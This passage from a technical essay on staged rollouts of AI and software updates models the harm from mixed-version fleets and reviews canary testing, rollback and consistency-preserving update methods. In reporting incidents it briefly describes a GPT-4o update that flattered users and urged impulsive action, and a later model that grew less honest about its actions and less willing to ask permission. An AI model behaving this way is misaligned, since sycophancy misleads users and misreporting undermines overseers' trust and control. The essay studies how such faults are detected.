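Another Waymo update was also only partly effective. On November 6, 2026, the company changed its software to keep cars away from closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes within days. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from such events and was still working on a full remedy later that month (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). An estimate of harm therefore needs a measured failure rate for the new version and cannot assume that a fix reduces the rate to zero.

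The number of days matters less if the operator stops the risky activity in the meantime. Zoox suspended all driverless service after a collision on April 8, 2025. It found that the fault appeared only above 40 miles an hour, and two days after the suspension it resumed service on slower roads. It resumed service everywhere only after confirming that every car had the new software. Zoox followed the same order in a later recall, updating every car on May 21, 2025, according to NHTSA.

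Waymo likewise restricted freeway driving in May 2026, but began resuming it on June 25, four days before the last car received the fix. How much cars with the old version drove on freeways in those four days depends on which cars Waymo allowed back first.

Restrictions can spread much faster than new software. On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car drove into floodwater. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar all 3,791 affected cars from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the notice in May. Such stopgaps can last for months. Zoox introduced temporary measures on April 29, 2024, and needed them on its retrofitted test cars until new software arrived three months later, according to NHTSA.

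Language models can change faster because they run in data centres, although outside cloud platforms may receive a fix later, as happened on Bedrock in 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, and collect data from it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. The example fleet takes more than a day to handle that many. An operator should therefore measure exposure in requests as well as hours.

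### A formula for accumulated harm

To turn exposure into expected harm, the operator needs a few quantities:

- *r*(*t*) is the number of requests an hour at time *t*.
- *f*(*t*) is the updated share of the fleet.
- *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the shares of requests that cause harm on the old and new versions.
- *c*(*t*) is the number of hand-overs an hour, in which one copy continues work that another began.
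- *m* is the share of mixed hand-overs that fail because the versions differ.

The expected harm over an interval of length *T* is then:

*H* = ∫₀ᵀ { *r*(*t*) [(1 − *f*(*t*)) *h*₁ + *f*(*t*) *h*₂] + *c*(*t*) · 2*f*(*t*)(1 − *f*(*t*)) · *m* } d*t*

The expression in square brackets is the average harm rate of a fleet whose copies work separately. The rest of the formula adds the failures that come from mixing. If the load balancer picks both copies at random, the chance of a hand-over from old to new is (1 − *f*)*f*, as is the chance of one from new to old, so the share of hand-overs that are mixed is 2*f*(1 − *f*). This share is zero when all copies match and largest, at one half, when the fleet is evenly split.

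In the example, *f* is constant within each stage, so the integral is a sum over three 24-hour stages. The table applies this sum to three updates.

| Hours | Requests to version 1 | Requests to version 2 | Added by a faulty update | Left by a delayed fix | Failed mixed hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 23.76 million | 0.24 million | 22 | 2,138 | 48 |
| 24–48 | 21.6 million | 2.4 million | 216 | 1,944 | 432 |
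| 48–72 | 12 million | 12 million | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Total | 57.36 million | 14.64 million | 1,318 | 5,162 | 1,680 |

Suppose version 2 is faulty and raises the harm rate from 1 in 100,000 requests to 1 in 10,000. Each request to version 2 then adds 0.00009 expected harms, and the staged rollout adds 1,318 in all. If the operator had updated every copy at the start, all 72 million requests would have gone to version 2 and added 6,480 expected harms. More than four fifths of the staged total comes from the last 24 hours, so an operator who found the fault and stopped at hour 48 would have added only 238.

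If nobody finds the fault, agreement increases the harm. From hour 72 the fleet causes 90 harms an hour, and in less than 15 hours it causes as many as it did during the whole mixed-version interval.

**A delayed fix.** Suppose instead that version 1 is faulty and version 2 lowers the rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 100,000. Staging the update leaves 57.36 million requests on the faulty version, which causes 5,162 harms that an immediate update would have avoided. Most of these harms occur early in the rollout, when the operator is most cautious.

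Suppose both versions are equally harmless on their own, but one in 1,000 hand-overs between copies running different versions fails. If the fleet makes 100,000 hand-overs an hour between randomly chosen copies, about 2 fail each hour when 1% of copies run the new version, 18 at 10% and 50 at 50%. The total is about 1,680 failures, all between hour 0 and hour 72.

All three fleets reach agreement at hour 72, so a report that they had done so would be identical in each case.

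### When staging costs more than it saves

Staging a faulty update prevents 5,162 harms (6,480 − 1,318), exactly as many as staging a fix allows, because the same 57.36 million requests stay on version 1 in both cases. The three-day schedule keeps as many requests on version 1 as holding the update back from everyone for 57.36 hours, which is also the average wait per copy.

A delay helps only if the update is likely to do more harm than good, and operators do not normally release updates they expect to be harmful. Suppose an update has a 90% chance of being the fix described above and a 10% chance of being a fault that increases harm by the same amount. If the operator stages the update and learns nothing during the rollout, there will be about 4,130 more expected harms than with an immediate release.

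A small chance of a severe fault can reverse this. If the update had a 10% chance of raising the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, staging would prevent about 516 harms on average, even though the update would still be a fix nine times out of ten.

For most updates, staging is therefore useful because the operator can stop early on evidence of a fault. An operator who follows a fixed schedule regardless gets the delay without that benefit. For an urgent fix to a known and serious fault, the operator has to weigh the continuing harm against the risk that the fix is itself defective. Waymo's engineers faced this choice in November 2025, when they released the school-bus fix ahead of the normal schedule but still spread it over 12 days.

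Reducing mixed hand-overs requires yet another schedule. They are rare near both ends of a rollout and most common in the middle, so an operator can reduce them by moving through the middle quickly. If the example fleet spent one hour at 50% instead of 24, that stage would cause 50 failures rather than 1,200. But if version 2 were faulty, moving to 100% after one hour would expose twice as many users to it for the remaining 23 hours. A steady rise from 0% to 100% over 72 hours would be worse than the staged schedule on both measures, with 2,400 failed hand-overs and 3,240 harms from a faulty update.

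If 1% of copies stayed on version 1 for 30 days after hour 72, random hand-overs would cause another 1,426 failures, almost as many as the rollout itself caused. If those copies never updated, the total would grow without limit. There would be fewer failures if the 1% were copies that serve pinned customers, because each pinned customer's requests all go to the same version and hand-overs between versions happen mainly through shared data.

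### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, but real rates vary over time. The school-bus fault could cause harm only when school buses were running, so a 12-day rollout in July would have carried far less risk than the same rollout in November. An operator so needs *r*(*t*) for situations where a fault can cause harm, as well as for traffic in general. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, which comes to roughly 3.4 million miles over the 12 days. Only a small part of that distance can have involved stopped school buses, and the share driven by cars without the fix fell as the rollout went on.

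The formula also assumes that the load balancer routes all users the same way. If an update goes to one region or group of customers first, *h*₁ and *h*₂ have to be the harm rates for those users. A medical service and a games company could have very different harm rates on the same version.

If version 2 can misread notes or files that version 1 stored, the operator should extend *T* past hour 72 and count each read of that old data as a mixed hand-over.

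*H* counts all events equally, so a rude answer and a leaked medical record each add one. An operator can calculate *H* separately for each kind of harm, or multiply each kind by a weight that the operator has to choose and justify.

### Harms that outlast agreement and rollback

Rolling back a faulty version brings *f* to zero and stops new harm from that version, but it doesn't undo the harm already done. If the operator of the example fleet discovers the fault at hour 72, returns every copy to version 1 at once, and can repair 60% of the damage, about 527 of the 1,318 added harms remain.

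The operator also has to find the harmful answers before it can repair anything. Version 2 has given 14.64 million answers by then, of which about 1,464 were harmful, including those that version 1 would also have given. Unless the operator has recorded which version answered each request, it has to search all 72 million.

How much an operator can repair depends on the kind of harm. An operator can restore a deleted file if a backup exists, and may recover part of a mistaken payment. Knight Capital could close its unwanted stock positions, but only at a large loss. No operator can undo the disclosure of a secret to a stranger or give back the time a patient lost by following bad advice.

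A coding agent's edits can remain in a program long after its developer has replaced the version that wrote them. Cursor measures how often Composer's edits persist in users' code, and counted a 2.28% rise as an improvement. If a version tended to introduce security flaws, updating the fleet would not remove those flaws from customers' programs. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. With a new version every five hours, Cursor could then replace a version before users had judged much of its work.

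A deployed version can also influence its successors, because Cursor trains each one on users' interactions with the last. At one point, Composer was increasingly asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the training method did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the method. If a harmful habit had spread in the same way, Cursor would have had to replace the version in which it first appeared and discard or retrain every later version that had inherited it.

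## What a staged rollout can detect before it goes further

Disagreement between copies helps an operator who wants to find a fault early and stop the rollout. It limits how many requests the fault can reach, and it lets the operator compare updated copies with those still running version 1 on the same day. Updating every copy at once brings agreement sooner, but the operator can then compare the new version only with records from before the update. Large online services stage changes almost universally. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) gives the example of LinkedIn, where more than 5,000 experiments a year all go through a gradual ramp-up.

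### CrowdStrike's update without stages

The 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen without a staged rollout. The company's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the file at 05:27 (CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). In those 78 minutes, the file affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but recovery took much longer, with about 99% of the sensors online again on July 29.

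CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the template for these files, which had 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values. Every earlier file accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the entries added in July required a specific match there, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

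CrowdStrike already staged updates to the sensor's code, releasing them to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered configuration files, which the company uses to respond quickly to new attacks.

A canary group would probably have caught this fault, because the crashes were prompt and obvious. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since started testing these files on a canary group, then releasing them to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each expansion.

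### How a canary test works

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the streaming company Netflix tests new software on real users. Netflix randomly assigns a small share of users to either the new version or a control group on the old one. Because assignment is random, the people in the two groups differ only by chance, which a statistical test can allow for. If users volunteered for the new version, any difference in results might come from the kind of people who volunteer.

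The operator also has to choose what to measure. Netflix records how long a title takes to start after the user presses play. The average delay can hide a serious problem, because a new version might start titles slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for those with poor connections. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. They also track how often titles start successfully, since a title that never starts has no delay to record. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for spikes in rule violations and for abnormal tool calls.

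#### Looking at the results more than once

A faulty version harms people in the canary group, so the operator wants to check the results constantly. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. Ten independent tests would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Repeated checks of a growing dataset reuse earlier data, so the rate rises more slowly, but it still rises with every check. Netflix's developers often checked repeatedly anyway, and then searched for faults that did not exist.

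Sequential tests solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. With *n* measurements and a permitted error rate α, a single look can place the true distribution within a margin ε of the observed one:

ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*)

To allow a look after every measurement, the statistician can divide α among all possible looks and give the *n*th look a share of 6α/(π²*n*²). These shares add up to α however long the test runs, and the margin becomes:

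ε = √(ln(π²*n*²/3α) / 2*n*)

Lindon and colleagues use a tighter formula with the same guarantee. After 10,000 measurements, with α at 5%, their margin is about 2.8 percentage points. This is about twice the 1.4-point margin for a single look, because it allows people to look at the results at any time.

#### When to stop

The test collects data until it meets one of two stopping rules. It reports a fault as soon as the evidence rules out "no difference" between the groups, or "no worse" if only deterioration matters. It passes the new version once the evidence rules out a difference as large as a tolerance the developer has chosen. Without a tolerance, a test of a harmless update might never end.

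In one Netflix test, the method took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped titles from playing. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect longer delays. The company's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on heavy traffic and on faults that software can record automatically.

A tolerance can also let small losses build up. If each of ten updates makes a service half a percentage point worse and the tolerance is one point, all ten can pass and leave the service five points worse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing important abilities with those of a fixed reference version rather than the latest one. Lonkar also requires developers to set the measures and tolerances before they see the results.

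#### Rolling back

When a test finds a fault, the operator has to restore the old version and keep it in place. OpenAI describes a failure to do so in a July 2026 report on its status page. A new configuration was incompatible with the services running it, and engineers rolled it back. The deployment system then automatically reinstalled it, so they had to roll it back again with a correctly placed block. The early stages of the rollout had also failed to catch the problem, and OpenAI plans longer testing and monitoring periods to detect such problems before a change reaches all users.

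Rollback also sometimes fails in experiments. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot whose skills were repeatedly upgraded. When an upgraded skill began to misbehave after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

### How each clean stage limits the next

Suppose version 2 must never show one user's data to another, and the operator stops the rollout if it does so even once. If version 2 leaks data at a rate of *h* per request, the chance of no leak in *n* independent requests is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* requests produce no leak, about 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the leak rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

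In the example rollout, the 1% stage handles 240,000 requests. If none of them causes a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1.25 in 100,000. The 10% stage handles 2.4 million requests, so at that rate it should cause at most about 30 leaks. If it also causes none, the operator has 2.64 million requests without a leak, and the upper bound for the 50% stage is much smaller.

| Clean stages so far | Clean requests | Upper bound per 100,000 | Next 24 hours | Expected leaks, at most |
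|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240,000 | 1.25 | 2.4 million requests at 10% | 30 |
| 1%, 10% | 2.64 million | 0.11 | 12 million requests at 50% | 14 |
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 14.64 million | 0.02 | 24 million requests at 100% | 5 |

Each stage provides evidence for the next. The limit on leaks in the next stage is three times the size of that stage divided by the number of clean requests so far, so the operator should avoid large jumps. Going straight from 1% to 100% for a day would raise the limit from 30 leaks to 300.

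These limits are cautious. A version that leaked often enough to cause 30 leaks in the 10% stage would almost always have leaked during the 1% stage, and the operator would have stopped the rollout. Allowing for the chance that the rollout reaches the 10% stage, the expected number of leaks in that stage is 2,400,000*h* × e^(−240,000*h*). This is at most about 3.7 for any *h*.

The same reasoning works after a few events. After one leak in *n* requests, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies an exact version of this bound to data-analysis software that a language model keeps revising. One of its methods deploys a revision only if the 95% upper bound on the revision's false-positive rate stays within a set limit in every simulated scenario.

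For harms that version 1 also causes, the operator can't reasonably require a stage with none. The faulty update considered earlier raises the harm rate from 1 in 100,000 requests to 1 in 10,000. In the 1% stage, it would cause about 24 harms, while a version as good as the old one would cause 2.4. The operator could stop the rollout at the tenth harm. The faulty version would reach that number after about ten hours, while a good one would reach it by chance in only about one rollout in 5,000. Stopping there limits the harms to ten, whereas the same fault would add more than 1,300 if nobody noticed it before hour 72.

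These calculations rest on four assumptions that are not safe to make for a language model: the operator notices every harm immediately, the first users resemble the rest, requests are independent, and the two versions do not affect each other.

### Harms that nobody notices in time

When a trial reports no side effects, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. In a rollout, if only one harm in 100 is detected, 240,000 requests with no detected harm provide no more evidence of safety than 2,400 would if every harm were detected. The upper bound on the harm rate then rises to 1 in 800 requests, and the 10% stage could cause 3,000 harms.

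Delayed detection has a similar effect. If harms take 48 hours to detect, the operator of the example fleet will start the 50% stage before learning anything from the earlier ones.

Obvious failures are detected quickly. In July 2025, a faulty code change at OpenAI caused high error rates for about 20 minutes in one model's API and 35 minutes in ChatGPT's search, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. But the following month, a change to Anthropic's serving software made Claude Opus 4.1 less capable for 56.5 hours, according to the company's notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In the example rollout, version 2 would answer about 5,800 requests in the first 35 minutes and 6.9 million in the first 56.5 hours.

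#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that a test on real users did not catch. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

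The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update because of the good results with users.

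A larger A/B test of the GPT-4o update might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval. The update could also have passed the test recommended in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which is to give a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic, watch it for 24 to 48 hours, and roll back if measures such as user satisfaction decline.

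OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and was sure of the problem by Sunday, three days after the rollout began. The example rollout would have been complete by then. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began.

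OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company cancelled the model's planned October release in September 2026. The model had become worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. These problems were found without a public rollout. A specific test before release is more useful than a small first stage for detecting a harm that users may not notice or may even enjoy.

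An operator can also test a new version on real traffic through shadow deployment, which means running it alongside the old version and withholding its output from users. In the robot simulations, Qin and colleagues found that shadow deployment revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that isolated tests alone missed. It cannot show how people respond to the new version over several days, which was the difficulty with GPT-4o.

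### First users who differ from the rest

A rollout stage that passes without failures is evidence only about the conditions it covered. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike had released four sets of rules based on the faulty template, and all four worked. This gave the company confidence, but none of the four had used the field that later caused the crash, so more releases of the same kind would not have tested it either.

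Staff can also be unrepresentative users. After the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026, Anthropic promised that more employees would use exactly the same build as the public, according to ice-ice-bear (2026). Many had been using a build for testing new features.

Random assignment makes the first users resemble the rest on average, but it provides little evidence about small groups. If 1% of requests concern medicines, the 1% stage includes only about 2,400 such requests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If this stage shows no failures on questions about medicines, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1 in 800, 100 times the bound for requests in general.

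The mix of users can also change between stages. A rollout that starts on a Saturday may reach few office workers until Monday. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that a company retrains because their inputs are changing. The company then compares the old and new versions while the inputs are still changing, and the same change may have corrupted the new version. The paper notes that researchers have given this problem little formal treatment.

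Requests from one person are not independent either. Suppose each user sends 50 requests in the 1% stage and always reaches the same copy. The 240,000 requests come from only 4,800 people. If a fault depends on something about the user, such as an old note in the model's memory, the stage has only 4,800 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 affected user in 1,600. The 10% stage could then include about 30 affected users, who would get 1,500 bad answers if the fault spoils every answer they receive.

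### Effects that depend on how many copies have changed

The 1% stage includes very few interactions between updated copies. If routing is random, the share of hand-overs that go from one updated copy to another is *f*², where *f* is again the updated share of the fleet.

| Updated share | Hand-overs between versions | Hand-overs between two updated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% |
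| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

With 100,000 hand-overs an hour, the 1% stage includes about 47,500 hand-overs between versions. If none of them fails, the upper bound on their failure rate is about 1 in 16,000, so the 10% stage should have at most 27 such failures. A rarer failure may appear only in the 50% stage.

The 1% stage includes only 240 hand-overs between two updated copies. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate for such hand-overs could still be as high as 1 in 80. Once the fleet agrees on version 2, every hand-over is between two updated copies, so an operator who jumped from 1% to 100% could face up to 1,250 failures an hour without warning.

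Some effects also change in size as an update spreads. In *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) show a LinkedIn experiment in which the measured effect of a change shrank as more participants received it. Their likely explanation is competition, since a feature that helps one advertiser win customers from others is worth less when the others have it too. Boyarsky and colleagues warn that an estimate from the first stage of a rollout may therefore not hold in the last stage.

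In an AI fleet, a new version may also harm the control group. For example, if version 2 writes misleading notes that copies on version 1 also read, answers from both versions get worse, and the difference between them understates the harm. If both were equally affected, a canary test would show no difference.

Han, Li and colleagues developed a test that can detect whether giving an update to some participants affects others. It measures how results changed between two stages for participants whose own treatment stayed the same. It then checks whether the change depends on how many of their contacts received the update, and compares this with what happens when the contacts' assignments are shuffled at random. For a fleet, the operator could select users who stayed on version 1 throughout the 1% and 10% stages. If those whose notes came increasingly from version 2 got worse answers, the versions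 are probably interacting.

An operator can also arrange the early stages to include more of the rare combinations. If the ten copies in the 1% stage hand work only to one another, they make 24,000 hand-overs between updated copies in a day instead of 240, and a clean result lowers the upper bound from 1 in 80 to 1 in 8,000. But such a group never exchanges work with the old version, so the operator also needs some updated copies that do.

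## Update rules that keep every intermediate state acceptable

A staged rollout usually reveals a fault only after it has affected someone. An operator may want to rule out some kinds of harm throughout the update, such as corrupting records that every copy uses. Eventual agreement cannot guarantee this, so engineers add a safety property and design the update so that no step can break it.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write down this requirement for computer networks that language-model agents help to run. If *x*ₜ is the state of the network at time *t*, *T* is the end of the rollout, and *I*(*x*) = 1 means that state *x* meets every required condition, then:

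∀*t* ∈ [0, *T*]: *I*(*x*ₜ) = 1

Their conditions concern traffic and require, for example, that data reach its destination and not circulate in a loop. For a fleet of AI models, *x*ₜ would include each copy's version and all the notes and files that the copies share.

The formula states a requirement but not how to meet it, and Bilal and colleagues present their equations as a vocabulary for comparing systems, not as theorems. Checking every state is infeasible, because 1,000 copies, each running one of two versions, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Database and network engineers have found ways to meet such requirements without checking every combination.

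### Adding an index to Google's F1 database

*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes F1, a database that Google built for its advertising business. Hundreds of servers read and write the same stored data, and each keeps its own copy of the schema, which describes the tables, columns and indexes. Administrators changed the schema twice a week. They had no reliable list of running servers, so they could not switch them all to a new schema at once.

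An index is a separate list that helps the database find rows quickly. Suppose a new schema adds an index of customers by city, and only some servers have loaded it:

1. A server with the new schema adds a customer in Oslo. It stores the customer's row and puts an entry in the index.
2. A server with the old schema deletes the same customer. Its schema has no index, so it removes the row and leaves the entry.

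The index now lists a customer who no longer exists, so a query that reads only the index returns deleted data. Conversely, if a server with the old schema adds a customer, it creates no index entry, so a search by city misses that customer. Both errors remain after every server has loaded the new schema, because loading a schema does not repair stored data.

F1 prevents these errors by adding the index in smaller steps, going from absent to delete-only, then write-only, and finally public. In the delete-only state, servers remove index entries when they delete or change a row, but never create entries or use the index to answer queries. In the write-only state, servers also create entries as needed, but still don't use the index for queries. Before the index becomes public and servers use it fully, a background program adds the missing entries for older rows.

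| States in use together | Changes to the index | Why the data stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| Absent and delete-only | No server creates entries | There are no entries to leave behind |
| Delete-only and write-only | Some servers create entries, and all of them remove entries | Some rows lack entries, but no query uses the index |
| Write-only and public | All servers create and remove entries | The index is complete before the step begins and stays complete |

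Each intermediate state is necessary. Going straight from absent to write-only would allow the Oslo error again. Going straight from delete-only to public would let a delete-only server add a customer without an index entry while other servers were searching the index.

Rae and colleagues prove that each step is safe. They call a change from one schema to another "consistency preserving" if, whenever the stored data are valid under both schemas, any operation under either schema leaves them valid under the other. As in Lamport's proof about the message buffer, no single operation can break the rule, so it doesn't matter how many servers have changed or in what order.

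The definition treats the two schemas alike, so a safe step is also safe in reverse. To remove the index, administrators go through the same states in the opposite order and delete its entries before the final step.

#### Leases

The proof covers only neighbouring states, so F1 must never use more than two schema versions at once. It enforces this limit with leases. Each server may use its schema for a few minutes and must then check the stored master copy to renew the lease. A server that cannot renew shuts down, and the system that manages the servers restarts it on a healthy machine.

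Administrators introduce at most one schema per lease period. By the time a third version appears, every server that was on the first has either moved to the second or lost the ability to save changes. A slow operation could still cause trouble if it started under a valid lease and finished much later, so each write carries a deadline after which the storage system rejects it.

A typical change took 10 to 20 minutes, or longer if the database had to fill in old rows. While changes were under way, the median write took 179 milliseconds instead of 107, but the median query was only 3.5% slower. Writing the proof also exposed two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running.

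#### The same steps for shared notes

Suppose version 2 of a model stores its notes about customers in a new format. Following F1's method, the operator would first give every copy software that can delete notes in the new format. It would then let copies write the new format while still relying on the old one, convert the existing notes, and finally let copies rely on the new format. If each of these three software changes took 72 hours, as in the example rollout, the update would take nine days plus the time to convert the notes. The first two changes need new serving code but no new weights, so the operator could probably make them faster.

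The limit of two versions would be a bigger change for some developers. A company that released a version every five hours, with about 14 rollouts in progress, would have 15 versions running at once. The operator would have to show that all 105 pairs of versions were compatible, whereas F1 never has more than one pair at a time.

AI fleets already share some data, as F1's servers do. As a copy reads a prompt, it builds a working memory called a key–value (KV) cache, and some operators store these caches for other copies to reuse. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that copies on old and new weights may use the same shared cache during a rolling update. A cache's contents depend on the weights that produced them, so a copy on version 2 could continue from a state that its own weights would not have produced.

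The simplest remedy is to label each cache entry with the model version that produced it and reuse it only with that version. vLLM, a widely used serving program, lets a request carry a "salt" that separates its cache entries from those of other requests, and an operator could include the version in that salt. Entries from different versions can still mix if a store outside the copies ignores the label. The new version also starts with an empty cache, so it has to process every long prompt again.

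### Keeping each task on one version

Network engineers have a different method, which prevents old and new rules from mixing. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with a network that must block remote logins by guests and unknown visitors but let all other traffic through. An entrance switch sends these untrusted users through filter 1, which blocks remote logins. It sends students through filter 2 and staff through filter 3, neither of which blocks anything.

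When untrusted traffic grows, the operator wants to move students to filter 3 and have filter 2 handle guests and block remote logins. Both the old and the new arrangement enforce the policy. But if the operator changes filter 2 first, students temporarily lose their remote logins. If the operator changes the entrance switch first, filter 2 lets guests' logins through.

A safe order exists here. The operator moves the students to filter 3, waits for their remaining data to leave filter 2, turns on blocking at filter 2, and then sends the guests there. Finding such an order takes careful reasoning even in a network this small, and for some changes no safe order exists.

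#### The two-phase update

The general solution is to label each packet, the unit in which networks send data, with a version number:

1. The operator installs the new rules on the internal switches beside the old ones. The new rules apply only to packets labelled 2, and no packet has that label yet.
2. The operator changes the entrance switches, one at a time, to label incoming packets 2.
3. After the last packets labelled 1 have left the network, the operator removes the old rules.

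Every packet then follows either the old configuration or the new one for its whole journey, which Reitblatt and colleagues call per-packet consistency. This is a stronger guarantee than updating every switch at the same instant would give, because packets already in transit would follow old rules for the first part of the journey and new rules for the rest. Likewise, even if every copy in a fleet changed version in the same second, any task in progress would still have used both versions.

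Reitblatt and colleagues prove that if the old and new configurations both meet a requirement on the path of a single packet, such as "never enters a loop", then every packet also meets it during a per-packet consistent update. This holds because each packet, apart from its label, takes a path that one of the two configurations could have produced alone.

Conversely, any update that preserves every requirement of this kind must be per-packet consistent. One such requirement is that a packet's path could have come from the old configuration alone or from the new one alone. Both configurations meet this requirement, so the update must preserve it, which rules out mixed paths.

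An operator who uses the method has to check only the old and new configurations, not the mixtures between them. The operator does not need a complete list of requirements, because the update preserves every requirement that both configurations meet. The method does not protect against a fault in the new configuration itself.

#### What this would take in a fleet

In a fleet, the load balancer would label each conversation or agent task with a version when it starts, and send all its later requests to copies running that version. If versions 1 and 2 each meet a requirement on a single task, every task in the mixed fleet also meets it, provided that tasks share nothing. In the example with 100,000 hand-overs an hour, no hand-over would be between versions, so none of the 1,680 expected failures would occur.

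The label has to cover tools as well as weights, and it has to stay attached to a call while it waits for approval, because the delayed calls in Kim and Kang's tests reached the wrong version of the tool.

The main drawback is that both versions must stay available for a while. In the network experiments, the switch with the largest increase held 80% to 100% more rules during a full two-phase update. Updating only the affected paths reduced this increase to between 9% and 66% in tests of ordinary routing. In tests of multicast, which sends the same data to a group of machines, the increase was often still 100%.

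An AI fleet has less spare memory, because a group of chips can often hold only one large model. Suppose the operator of the example fleet wants to update 90 more copies at hour 24, and some of their tasks have eight hours left. Those copies must stop accepting new tasks and finish the old ones before loading version 2. For up to eight hours, the operator must either manage with less capacity or pay for spare copies.

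Some tasks may never finish. Reitblatt and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended their guarantee from single packets to flows, which are streams of related packets such as one user's connection to a server. The old rule for a group of users can expire only when none of them has an active connection, and in a large group somebody always does. Chatbot conversations have the same problem, since a user can return to one after months.

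Keeping tasks on one version is also risky when that version is faulty, because the same users keep getting bad answers, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. An operator therefore needs a time limit for tasks and a way to stop or move them sooner if the old version turns out to be dangerous.

Moving a task is possible but does not preserve the guarantee. *LiveLoRA* (2026) considers agents whose weights change while they work, through small add-on sets of weights called LoRA adapters. If such an agent keeps using its existing KV cache after a change, it mixes versions. Reprocessing the whole history with the new weights avoids this, but takes more computation as the history gets longer. *LiveLoRA* restricts which parts of the model can change so that it can convert the cache with little computation, then switches the adapter, the cache and the next-token scores together.

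After the switch, the model's internal state matches its new weights. But the conversation still contains text the old version wrote, and the agent may already have acted on it. The task as a whole has used both versions, so the theorem about unmixed paths no longer applies.

#### Memory shared between tasks

Per-packet consistency covers each packet separately, not relations between packets such as congestion or arrival order. For AI agents, the most important such relation is shared memory. If a task on version 2 saves a note and a task on version 1 later reads it, version 1 may misinterpret the note even though each task stayed on one version.

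F1's corrupted index is an example of this. One operation ran entirely under the new schema and the other entirely under the old one, but the data still became corrupt.

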